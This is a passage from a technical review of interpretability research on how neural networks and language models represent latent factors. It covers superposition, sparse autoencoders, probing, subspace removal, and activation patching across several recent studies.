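A much smaller example shows how networks with identical outputs can respond so differently to a change in their weights. Suppose two networks both compute |x|, whose graph is a V. The first has one unit that computes |x| and multiplies it by a weight of 1. The second has one unit for positive x and another for negative x, each with a weight of 1. Raising the first network's weight to 1.5 makes both arms of the V steeper, while raising one of the second network's weights to 1.5 makes only one arm steeper.

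Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if the network represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent, such as an apple's stem and its colour, affect each other. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the problem in causal terms by noting that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still differ when someone intervenes.

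The team used two checks to test whether the trained network was orderly along directions that don't line up with single units. Principal component analysis made the hidden patterns only slightly more organised. Changing weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any particular set of axes, still distorted the trained network's skull but changed the evolved network's skull in an orderly way. Networks with a more conventional activation function were also disorganised.

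### How much one picture can show

A latent factor has to vary, but the training data are the 65,536 pixels of one skull, with no second picture that differs only in having its mouth open. Nothing in the data therefore favours representing the mouth separately. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that even the most compressed description of a skull might leave out winking and jaw movements. The evolved network's ancestors, by contrast, produced many other pictures, and people chose among them.

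Symmetry, by contrast, is present in the data. The two sides of the skull nearly match, so the trained network could have computed their common pattern once for both sides. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gradient descent can miss a regularity, but much weaker evidence that it fails to separate factors that vary.

The link to sequence models is mostly an analogy. Kumar and colleagues compare the whole picture to everything a language model can do, and each pixel to one input and its response. They also give some behavioural evidence from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In all three attempts, it correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for different objects, but a single mechanism for addition could also fail if it received worse information about animals.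 GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which they acknowledge could mean either a unified mechanism or better coverage of separate cases. They also accept that more data or newer architectures may reduce the problem.

### Replies to the fractured-representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the search process matters more than the evolutionary algorithm. They cite earlier work in which the same algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced much larger networks than the original search had. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) partly supports this. It describes a rerun of Picbreeder with AI models that can interpret images in place of the human visitors. When the researchers changed the weights of a resulting network that drew a skull, the pictures mostly still looked like skulls, but the network did not neatly separate features such as mouths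 and eyes.

Architecture also affects the structure a network learns. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, randomised its other weights and retrained it with gradient descent, and some of the symmetry returned. They also started from a dense trained network and repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three standard pruning methods did not produce comparable structure with the same number of weights.

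Do and colleagues score a network by the share of its weights that can be changed slightly while an AI model still recognises the picture. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell quickly in shallower and deeper networks. The score is imperfect because it also counts weights that have almost no effect.

Two members of the original team, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, have since tried to improve gradient descent itself. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network alongside the main one. The second network compresses the main network's activations into as few as two numbers and tries to reconstruct them. The main network's training objective then becomes

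total loss = task loss + λ · reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure towards compressible activations. The second network learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, so that it doesn't adapt to the irregular ones.

On a picture of a butterfly, this produced more symmetrical hidden units than ordinary training. The results varied with the random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

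The team also trained transformers on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new problems. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems, while the best version of the new method took 8,000. In one setting, a second network with fixed random weights reduced the number of steps to 33,000, so some of the benefit may come simply from pressure to use few dimensions.

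These results count against the idea that gradient descent can't find regular representations. They don't show that the new method separates latent factors, since the butterfly is still one picture and the division experiments measured accuracy. Sheppard and colleagues consider the evidence for large language models mixed. Researchers have found orderly structures for days of the week and colours, but changes to a prompt that don't affect its meaning can harm performance. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that topics with more training data may be better organised.

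### Superposition

Sharing directions can also be the best solution a network has. Elhage and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. A feature here is a number that is usually zero and becomes positive when something is present. The network computes

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of features, h is the compressed vector and x′ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

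Suppose there are two features, each either 0 or 1, and h is a single number. One option is to store only the first feature. Another is to use +1 for the first and −1 for the second, so that both share one line. With b = 0, the results are:

| True features | Stored number when shared | Reconstruction when shared | Reconstruction when only the first is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
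| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Sharing fails only when both features are present. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are present in one case out of 400. With the best choice of b for each option, the expected squared error is about 0.005 for sharing and 0.048 for storing only the first feature. If each is present half the time, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.33 compared with 0.25 for storing only the first feature.

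In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes that these directions can form regular polygons. For example, five features in a plane might point to the corners of a pentagon. When features are less sparse, the toy model instead gives the most important ones their own orthogonal dimensions and drops the rest.

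In the original model, some features mattered more than others. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes them all equally important and finds that a network may still leave some out. The features it does represent can have orthogonal directions unless they outnumber the dimensions, in which case their directions have to overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses 100 features and 20 hidden units to study whether overlap makes networks easier to fool with small changes to their input. It also points out that superposition can't be measured exactly in real models, because that would require knowing their true features.

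Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. But in the toy model, overlap gives the lowest loss when features are sparse and dimensions are limited, so better training would not remove it. Overlapping directions alone are therefore not enough to show that training has gone wrong.

The toy model's assumptions differ from those of Shai and colleagues in several ways:

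| | Toy model of superposition | Five-factor transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables | many features, usually absent | five factors, always in some state |
| Available space | fewer dimensions than features | 48–480 dimensions, when 10 are enough |
| Training task | reconstruct every feature | predict the next token |

The experiments don't test what happens when a transformer's residual stream is too small to represent all the factors separately. The five-factor design would also be hard to extend to that case, because it needs a token for every combination of sub-tokens, and the vocabulary would become enormous long before the factors filled the residual stream.

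Both results could hold in one language model, which could give language its own subspace and still store thousands of rare topics in overlapping directions. Language resembles one of the five factors because every text is in some language, whereas a rare topic, such as a particular village, resembles a sparse feature because almost no texts mention it.

### A Sudoku model organised by the rules

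A network can also look disorganised because researchers looked for the wrong parts. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each move is one token, such as "row 3, column 5 is 9". The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

In Sudoku, each digit must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box of a 9 × 9 grid. Earlier work on the board game Othello had found that a transformer represented the board cell by cell, so the researchers first used linear probes to read the digit in each Sudoku cell. These probes never exceeded about 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfectly accurate in the middle layers.

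Another set of probes predicted whether a digit could still legally go in a given cell, also with perfect accuracy in layers 4 to 6. A probe can compute this from information about rows, columns and boxes, so the result doesn't show that the model stores information by cell. For the digit 5, the probe can add 1 for each of the cell's row, column and box that already contains a 5. The 5 is still allowed only if the total is zero. This total isn't enough to tell whether the cell itself contains a 5, because it can be 3 either when the cell holds a 5 or when the cell is empty and there are 5s elsewhere in its row, column and box.

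The angles between the probes support this explanation. If each probe combines equally weighted, orthogonal directions for one row, one column and one box, the cosine similarity between two cells' probes should be ⅓ when they share one of these and ⅔ when they share two. The measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that shared none. The probe weights may not match the directions the model uses, though.

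To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its activations as if a digit had already been placed. This changed the model's preferred move in about 99% of cases. However, the test is not very specific, because the same change in the earliest layers, before the stable representation had formed, altered the preferred move at least 95% of the time. In a better test, the researchers replaced the output of an attention head that focused on columns 4 to 6 with its average value. The scores of illegal moves in those columns then rose, while those of illegal moves in a comparison region fell slightly.

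Cells become important again in the last layer, where 91 units each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left and raise the scores of all moves in that cell. So the model seems to use rows, columns and boxes to apply the rules, and cells to choose a move.

The parts of a model therefore don't have to be the ones a person would try first, and they can differ from layer to layer. They also don't have to be independent causes of the data. Placing a 5 changes the status of a row, a column and a box at once, but tracking all three makes it easy to check whether a move is legal. A researcher who had tried only the first set of probes would have missed most of the model's structure, though Kniazev and Fijalkow studied only one model and one kind of puzzle.

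### Evidence about a common cause

In the Sudoku model, the moves determine the whole position. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) studies a case with uncertainty. It trained 45 tiny transformers, each with a 16-dimensional residual stream, on groups of three tokens. Each group has an underlying parent variable and two child variables, all of which are either plus or minus. Each child matches the parent with a fixed probability, such as 80%. The tokens appear in random order, so the model often has to infer the parent from one or both children. At 80%, the parent is plus with probability 80% after seeing one plus child and 94% after seeing two.

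Each token stands for one variable with one value, and the researchers split its embedding accordingly:

token vector = average + variable part + value part + interaction part

The interaction part is what remains after subtracting the variable and value parts. Suppose that, along one direction, changing minus to plus moves the parent's token from −3 to 3 and each of its two children's tokens from −1.5 to 1.5. The value part for plus is the average of the three tokens' positions at plus, which is 2. The interaction part for plus is then 1 for the parent and −0.5 for each child.

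The evidence is that the table's main directions of variation nearly matched the three parts, even though those directions were calculated without labels. The existence of the parts is not evidence, because any table of token vectors can be split in this way. If the directions matched the parts exactly, the parts would also be orthogonal in the residual stream.

The variable part was by far the largest, and the interaction part was small. Almost all of the interaction was a difference between the parent and the children. This makes sense because the parent's token determines its value, while a child's token only makes a value more likely. The small departure from a pure sum may therefore carry useful information.

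The models split the evidence about the parent between one direction and the overall size of the vector. After attention, the direction showed whether the evidence favoured plus or minus, but it had the same value for one plus child as for two. The extra confidence from a second plus child came from the final normalisation step, which divides the vector by its size. Attention roughly averages the tokens seen so far, and their variable parts partly cancel, so the vector is smaller after two children than after one. Dividing by this smaller size amplifies the evidence about the parent.

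The belief about the parent therefore depends on the part of the vector that records which variables have appeared. Two kinds of information can have separate directions and still affect each other when a later step uses the length of the whole vector. When the researchers moved the activations along the belief direction, the predictions for the parent and the unseen child still changed together, approximately as Bayes' rule requires.

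For one set of tokens, the models were never trained to predict the parent after both children. They still made reasonable predictions in these cases, but with too little confidence, because the vector didn't shrink enough. Mohammadpour and Franke caution that the results don't transfer directly to large models.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The most important difference is probably the data. Shai and colleagues trained on many sequences in which all five factors varied, whereas the skull network was trained on one fixed picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two, four, eight or many more skulls. If the mouths and eyes varied independently in those pictures, the experiment would show whether gradient descent learns to separate them. Overlap is also more likely when a network represents many rare features in a small space.

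The training objective may also affect the structure. Predicting the 432 tokens favours an additive last layer, whereas matching the colours of one picture does not. The Sudoku model has to rule out illegal moves, so tracking rows, columns and boxes is useful even though they are not independent.

Finally, Kumar and colleagues looked mainly at individual units and the effects of changing weights, while Shai and colleagues looked at subspaces of activations. A network could keep its factors in orthogonal subspaces and still have weights that affect several factors at once. Researchers could help settle this by applying both methods to the same networks. They could change the weights of a five-factor transformer one at a time, and measure the overlap between the mouth and eye subspaces in a network trained on many skulls.

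## Measurements in pretrained language models

In the training experiments, researchers chose the data, so they knew its structure in advance. Pretrained language models learned from ordinary text, and nobody has a list of the factors behind it. Researchers can still write test documents with known factors and examine how a pretrained model represents them, or search the model's activations for shapes that theory predicts.

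### Two timers in one document

Zhang and Marin-Llobet built documents that switch language every three sentences and topic every four. They looked for two variables, a timer that counts the sentences since the last change of language and another that counts them since the last change of topic. A language timer of 2 means that the next sentence will be in the other language, so tracking it helps prediction.

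Each sentence is a four-word statement such as "The lamp is bright". Each schedule starts at a random point, which makes the timers independent. The researchers ran 100 documents through ten pretrained models with about one to seven billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the end of each sentence, halfway through the layers. Linear decoders identified the language timer's value (0, 1 or 2) with 84–96% accuracy. Accuracy for the topic timer was only 40–53%, compared with 33% for guessing, so all results for that timer are less certain.

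To find where a timer's information lies, they averaged the vectors for each of its three values and removed every vector's component in the plane through those three averages. They then trained a new decoder on what was left, using separate documents for finding the plane, training the decoder and testing it.

| Average accuracy | Nothing deleted | Language timer's plane deleted | Topic timer's plane deleted |
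|---|---|---|---|
| Language timer | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic timer | 48.6% | 48.1% | 39.9% |

Deleting the language plane removes 84% of the language timer's above-chance signal, while deleting the topic plane removes 1.6%. Deleting the topic plane removes 57% of the topic timer's signal, while deleting the language plane removes about 3%.

The two planes are not orthogonal, though. Their closest directions are 54 degrees apart on average, compared with 80 degrees for unrelated planes in the same space. Each plane also contains some information about the other timer. A decoder given only the topic plane identifies the language timer with an accuracy 16.6 percentage points above chance. A placebo plane gives 11.1 points on average, and more than the topic plane in one model, so some of this accuracy is not specific to the timers.

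Removal can be this selective even when the planes overlap. Suppose each timer moved the vector along a single line, and the two lines were 54 degrees apart. A language change of length 1 would have a component of length 0.59 along the topic line, so a decoder could read the language timer from that line alone. Deleting the topic line would still leave a language change of length 0.81, which is easy to read if there is little noise. Selective removal therefore shows that the timers use different directions, but not that these directions are orthogonal.

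Much of the overlap comes from one shared direction, which carries about 47% of the language plane's decoding signal. Without it, the remaining directions are 78 degrees apart. Across six kinds of event, including changes of speaker and punctuation, a single shared plane recovered 78.5% of the signal from the separate planes. The models may therefore encode a general measure of how long ago something changed, along with more specific information about what changed.

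### Do the timers' contributions add?

A joint representation could also pass the removal test, even though it stores only combinations. In the earlier example, the network has one coordinate for each combination of language and topic, and its average vector is (½, ½, 0, 0) for English and (0, 0, ½, ½) for German. Deleting the direction between these averages makes them equal, so a linear decoder can no longer distinguish the languages. But the direction between the two topic averages is at right angles to the deleted one, so the topic remains perfectly readable.

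Additivity is a better test for joint storage. If each timer contributes its own vector, the average activation for language timer a and topic timer b is

μ(a, b) = m + uₐ + v_b

where m is the overall average. Whatever this formula misses is interaction between the timers. With three values each, a network that gave every combination its own perpendicular vector of equal length would have 50% interaction. Its nine averages would vary equally in eight dimensions, and the separate contributions would cover only four of them.

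In the ten models, interaction accounted for 5.2% to 16.8% of the variance among the averages, with a mean of 10.1%. Shuffling the timer labels raised the share to about 50%. Some interaction appears even when the true structure is exactly additive, because averages over a limited number of documents are noisy. Zhang and Marin-Llobet estimated that this noise alone would produce 5.2%, about half the measured mean.

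They also fitted two formulas to the averages from half of the documents and used each to predict the averages from the other half. The additive formula explained 81.0% of the variance, and a formula with a free vector for each of the nine combinations explained 78.2%. The free formula did better in three models, but by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence against fully joint storage.

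The language timer's contribution to the vector is more consistent than the topic timer's. A given change in the language timer moved the vector in similar directions whatever the topic timer's value, with an average cosine similarity of 0.86. This was only slightly below the similarity of 0.89 between estimates from two halves of the documents. For the topic timer, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.59, so its contribution is also harder to measure.

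### Longer schedules and real conversations

Three averages always fit in a plane, so the first experiment could not show how many dimensions a longer timer would use. The researchers therefore tested timers with up to 51 values on four models. They kept enough dimensions to explain 90% of the variance among each timer's averages, and measured the signal as the correlation between a decoder's predictions and the true values.

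| Values per timer | Dimensions kept | Signal lost: own subspace deleted | Signal lost: other timer's subspace deleted | Signal lost: random subspace deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 84.9% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 6 | 2.50 | 75.3% | 0.44% | 0.31% |
| 11 | 3.25 | 79.9% | 2.05% | 0.53% |
| 21 | 3.48 | 79.8% | 2.96% | 0.69% |
| 51 | 3.98 | 84.6% | 4.86% | 0.76% |

The separation becomes less clean as the timers get longer, but deleting a timer's own subspace still does far more damage than deleting the other's. The subspaces also stay small. Fifty-one unrelated values could need 50 dimensions, but about four are enough here, probably because neighbouring values have similar vectors.

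The pattern also appeared in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. In 3,000 human-written conversations, the researchers timed the last emotional remark and the last use of the most common type of utterance. Deleting a timer's own plane lowered accuracy by 30.1 percentage points, and deleting the other plane lowered it by 3.8. The ratio of the first drop to the second was smaller than in the artificial documents, where irregular switching times had made almost no difference.

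### A shift that changes the decoder but not the output

Only the decoders received the altered vectors, so these measurements do not show that the models use the timers. Zhang and Marin-Llobet therefore also looked at the models' predictions.

The researchers first checked whether the models had learned the schedule. Two sentences after a language switch, another switch is due in a document with a three-sentence schedule, but not in one with a four-sentence schedule. They compared the probabilities of an English and a German next sentence with the same meaning. After they subtracted the same comparison made one sentence earlier, being due for a switch multiplied the odds of the other language by 6 to 63. All ten models showed this effect, while an untrained model showed the opposite.

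They then tried to produce this effect artificially by adding the vector that leads from the average for language timer 1 to the average for language timer 2. If the models read the timer from this plane, adding the vector should raise the odds of a switch. At full strength, it raised them by only about 0.5% on average. An equally long shift along the topic timer's plane raised them by about 0.9%, and the language shift had the larger effect in only five of the ten models.

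Shifts of this kind changed the decoder's output to the intended value 94.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for random shifts of the same length. But a high rate was nearly guaranteed, because the decoder was trained on vectors arranged around the same averages.

The failure has at least two possible explanations. The models may use other directions to predict the switch, in which case the planes only reflect information that the models process elsewhere. Or the intervention may have been too small, since it altered only one token's vector in one layer, and a transformer can recompute the timer from the earlier sentences. The researchers suggest intervening across several layers and tokens, which could help distinguish these explanations.

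### Sparse autoencoders

To find the planes, the researchers had to know the timers' values. When nobody knows which variables to look for, a common starting point is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the standard version. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of numbers a₁, …, a_m, called latents, and its decoder computes

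ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

where each dⱼ is a fixed direction of length 1. Training minimises

½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_m|)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises large latents, so most latents are zero for any one token. The dictionary usually contains more directions than the activations have dimensions, because the method assumes that the model stores its features in superposition. Researchers interpret each latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

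One direction per latent suits a feature that is present to some degree, but other features need several dimensions. In the language model Mistral-7B, for example, the months of the year form a ring. If a feature's vectors form a circle and only one latent can be active at a time, it takes 16 lines through the centre to approximate every point to within 10% of the radius, and 32 lines for 5%. Two perpendicular directions would be enough if both could be active together.

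The penalty on large latents also encourages splitting. With two perpendicular directions, the point (1, 1) needs two latents of size 1, for a penalty of 2λ. With an extra diagonal direction, it needs only one latent of about 1.41, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such directions can lower the training loss even when the original ones already span the feature's subspace. A sparse autoencoder may therefore split one factor across many latents, and researchers still have to work out which latents belong together. Dalili and Mahdavi propose an autoencoder that learns small subspaces instead of single directions. It kept the ring of months largely in one group, but it reconstructed activations less accurately in matched tests on GPT-2.

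### A search for triangles in Gemma-2-9B

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) used groups of latents to look for traces of hidden states in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. The search rests on the finding that small transformers trained on a hidden Markov model with three states arrange their predictive vectors in a triangle, with one corner for each state. With more states, the shape is a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent. These shapes are all called simplexes. If Gemma tracks a hidden property of ordinary text in a similar way, its activations might contain simplexes too.

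The search had three steps:

1. Levinson took a published sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents for layer 20 and sorted the latents' directions into 512 groups, and separately into 768, so that each group lay close to a low-dimensional subspace.
2. For each candidate group, a network then described the group's contribution to the residual stream as a weighted mixture of corner points. The weights add up to one, like probabilities.
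3. Levinson kept groups whose contributions fitted a shape with at least three corners.

This left 13 candidates, 11 of them triangles and two with four corners. As a control, Levinson sorted the latents into random groups, and three of these passed the same screening. In a trial on a small transformer with five known processes, the method had recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

Three latents that each respond to a different kind of text could form the corners of a triangle even if the model used each latent on its own, without any mixture of probabilities. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did, using the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most.

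Five of the 13 candidates passed. Three passed for activations near the corners and four for activations inside the shape, including two that passed for both. Near the corners, the best candidate's position explained 61% of the variance, while its best latent explained 54%.

Levinson's account of the controls is inconsistent. According to the text, no random group passed either version, but according to the caption of the results table, one passed for activations inside the shape. The table's rows match the text, since no random group beat its best latent on any of the 50 tokens there.

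Three controls are too few to be convincing, even if none passed. If random groups were as likely to pass as the candidates, all three would still fail about 29% of the time. The test also compares a position, which has two or three free coordinates, with a single latent. A group that combined two unrelated signals could therefore pass without representing probabilities. Levinson acknowledges this possibility for the best candidate, which has 26 latents and no clear interpretation. Comparing the position with the best two or three latents together would be a fairer test.

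The steering results are inconclusive. Levinson pushed the residual stream towards one corner while Gemma generated text, and another language model judged whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The best scores for the eight candidates with clear enough descriptions ranged from 0.118 to 0.419, compared with 0.150 to 0.358 for the random groups.

The highest-scoring candidate also passed the prediction test. The corners of its triangle seem to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. However, the second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unsteered text, and steering worked mainly between the other two. Two corners form a line, which is no different from an ordinary one-dimensional feature. Inside the triangle, where a mixture should matter most, position was a worse predictor than a single latent.

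These results are preliminary evidence that Gemma contains some belief-like shapes. They don't show whether it represents several factors separately, because Levinson studied each group on its own and had no true labels for the hidden states.

### Orthogonality and hierarchies of concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) study nested concepts, such as animal, bird and parrot. They argue that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus an orthogonal vector that narrows "animal" to "bird".

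They argue that adding a good vector for "animal" to the model's last-layer vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between *cat* and *dog*. Adding a vector v changes the difference between the two words' scores by v · (g(cat) − g(dog)), where g gives each word's output vector. This change must be zero, so all animal words must have the same dot product with v. For the same reason, adding the animal vector should not change the odds between birds and other animals. They show that the bird vector minus the animal vector represents exactly this contrast, so it must be orthogonal to the animal vector.

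The angles depend on how one measures them. As the theorems about next-token predictors showed, a model's predictions do not determine the angles in its last layer. Park and colleagues first whiten the space, rescaling it so that the output vectors of the whole vocabulary vary equally in every direction. Without whitening, the predicted orthogonality does not appear. Whitening is meant to approximate an inner product whose definition requires concepts that can vary separately, such as a text's language and the sex of its subject, to be orthogonal.

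They tested the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The cosine between a category's vector and the vector added to it to reach a subcategory was close to zero, as predicted. They also computed how shifting the last-layer vector from plant to animal would change the model's word scores. The shift raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the difference between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.22. This calculation involves only the output vectors, so it does not test how the model processes a text.

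### Random concepts with the same geometry

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply for the 2025 ICLR conference, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the orthogonality is trivial. They found much the same geometry when they repeated the analysis with nonsense categories made of unrelated words, and again with the output vectors of an untrained model. They attribute this to whitening, which pushes the output vectors apart, and to the fact that random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

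An example with three tokens shows how a made-up hierarchy can satisfy the theorem. Suppose the tokens have perpendicular output vectors of length 1. Category P contains all three, and subcategory Q contains only the first. If each category's vector is the average of its members, P is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and Q is (1, 0, 0). The refinement from P to Q is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and its dot product with P is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. It makes no difference what the tokens mean. (Golechha and colleagues use sums instead of averages in a similar example, and their version of this product is actually −2, but averages repair the argument.)

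High dimensionality alone can't explain the result. If the vectors for "animal" and "bird" were unrelated and perpendicular, their difference would not be perpendicular to either. If they also had equal lengths, the cosine between "bird" minus "animal" and the animal vector would be −0.71. In a later version of their paper, Park and colleagues tested this by pairing each category with a random parent, and the cosines were far from zero. In the three-token example, overlapping membership produces the orthogonality, since Q's only member also belongs to P.

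Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. He also replied to the critics' emotion examples, pointing out that they had plotted joy words without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated one, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, so the two were not orthogonal.

The revised paper also has a control for overlapping membership. The team shuffled the output vectors among the words, which keeps each category's membership but removes any link to meaning, and the orthogonality remained. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a subcategory's sample was no longer fully contained in its parent's. The cosine then fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero with the real ones.

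Meaning therefore contributes to the result, and the reply's description of it as trivial is too strong. But the property is modest, because the refinement is perpendicular to the animal vector as long as bird words are, on average, about as strongly "animal" as animal words in general. Any category whose members share a common component will tend to meet this condition.

The structure doesn't require a language model either. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They prove that this is enough to produce a hierarchical arrangement in word2vec, an older method that represents words by their co-occurrence. For a small hierarchy of organisms, one of the largest directions of variation separates animals from plants, and smaller ones separate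 birds from fish and flowers from trees. The output vectors of Gemma-2B follow a similar pattern. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concepts or a special mechanism for hierarchies.

Later work has moved beyond output vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to earlier layers and to names that span several tokens, which the original method couldn't handle. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the refinements are nearly orthogonal to their parent concepts at every layer. Controls for overlapping membership also matter in these measurements, because averages over nested groups of examples can be orthogonal in any layer.

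None of this is direct evidence about simultaneous factors, because hierarchical orthogonality concerns how a model divides one concept into finer ones, as with "animal" and "bird", where every bird is also an animal. A direct-sum representation of language and topic concerns two variables that can change separately, since a text on any topic can be in English or German.

### Swapping an inferred country

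Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested whether a model uses such a variable separately. They gave Gemma-2-27B lists of pairs to complete, such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the right answer is *Ottawa*, the capital of the country Oshawa is in. The list never names the countries or explains the rule, so the model has to infer both. In other lists, the first item in each pair was a university or a landmark, or the answer was the country's telephone code.

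The country and the type of answer are two latent factors. To find out whether the model handles them separately, the team used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another:

1. They ran the model on a list that asks for a telephone code and ends with a Canadian place, and saved its activations.
2. They ran it on a list that asks for a capital and ends with *Florence*, where the right answer is *Rome*.
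3. They repeated the second run, but replaced the output of two attention heads in layer 24 with the saved output from the first.

The model should now favour Canada's telephone code if the two heads carried the whole answer, or Canada's capital if they carried only the country. In the example Hong and colleagues describe, the model put considerable probability on *Ottawa*, which is not the right answer to either list.

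When the team transferred countries from university-and-code lists to city-and-capital lists, the new country's capital reached the model's top ten predictions at least 73% of the time and became the top prediction more than 40% of the time. Before the transfer, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

The heads' outputs were also more similar for lists with the same country than for lists with different ones, regardless of the type of answer required. The swap had a much smaller effect with two example pairs than with 20. The smaller Gemma-2-2B had a weaker and noisier version of the same mechanism. A second set of puzzles, linking products to founders through an unnamed company, gave similar evidence, although the model was less accurate on them.

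A different set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, responds to the type of answer. The team found them by comparing lists that differed only in answer type. Because the country was the same, this comparison can't show whether transferring the answer type would leave a different country unchanged. The team also compared outputs within each set of heads, so we don't know whether the country and the answer type occupy separate subspaces once both are in the residual stream.

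In the same paper, small transformers trained from scratch learned tasks such as adding an unknown number k to each input. Their internal vectors for different values of k lay almost exactly on a line, and moving a vector along the line changed the number the model added. The models clearly used a simple representation of a latent variable, but with only one variable, the result can't show whether models represent several variables separately.

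### What would count as separate use

Decoding, removal and steering answer different questions, and success in one doesn't imply success in another.

| Method | What success establishes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a factor | its value is linearly readable | the model doesn't use it, or stores it jointly with others |
| Deleting a subspace and training a new decoder | most of the readable information depends on that subspace | the model doesn't use it, or stores it jointly with others |
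| Steering or swapping activations | the model's output depends on what changed | the change also affects other factors, or pushes the model into an unnatural state |

Deleting a subspace and running the rest of the model on the altered vector can also test whether the model uses that subspace. However, performance may drop only because the altered vector is unlike any that occurred in training. Swapping activations between two real runs reduces this problem because each part comes from a state the model produces, though the combination may still be unusual.

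To show that a model uses two factors separately, an experiment has to change each factor's part in turn. Each change should alter the output in the way expected for that factor and leave the other factor's effects intact. Random changes of the same size should do neither. None of these studies meets this standard for two subspaces of the same residual stream. Hong and colleagues come closest, because they changed the country while preserving the type of answer, but they did so in only one direction and for attention heads instead of subspaces.

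The timer documents would suit a complete test, in which researchers copy the activations in the language timer's subspace from one document into another, across several layers and all the tokens of a sentence. The odds of a language switch should then follow the first document's schedule, while the odds of a topic change should still follow the second's. Copying the activations in the topic timer's subspace should have the reverse effect.
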